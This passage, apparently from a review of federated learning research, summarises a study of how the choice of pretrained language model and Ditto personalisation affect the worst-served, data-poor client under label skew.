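Naseer and colleagues studied the worst-served client directly, though under label skew rather than domain skew. They ran 313 experiments with three pretrained language models of similar size that differed mainly in their training text (general web pages, tweets or medical abstracts). The clients kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only small added layers. The worst-served client gained most from the models that, before any federated training, best predicted missing words in the task's own text. Across nine pairs of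 model and dataset, the rank correlation between prediction error and that client's gain was −0.87. The researchers then correctly predicted the result for a fourth model in advance.

Ditto did little for the worst-served client in these experiments, recovering only 4 to 12% of the difference between local-only training and FedAvg. This was probably because the smallest clients had about 20 examples for training a personal model. Naseer and colleagues also found no sign that the smallest client's update conflicted with the group's, since the two were close to orthogonal. In their setting, the choice of pretrained model and the averaging protected the data-poor client, and personalisation removed most of that protection.
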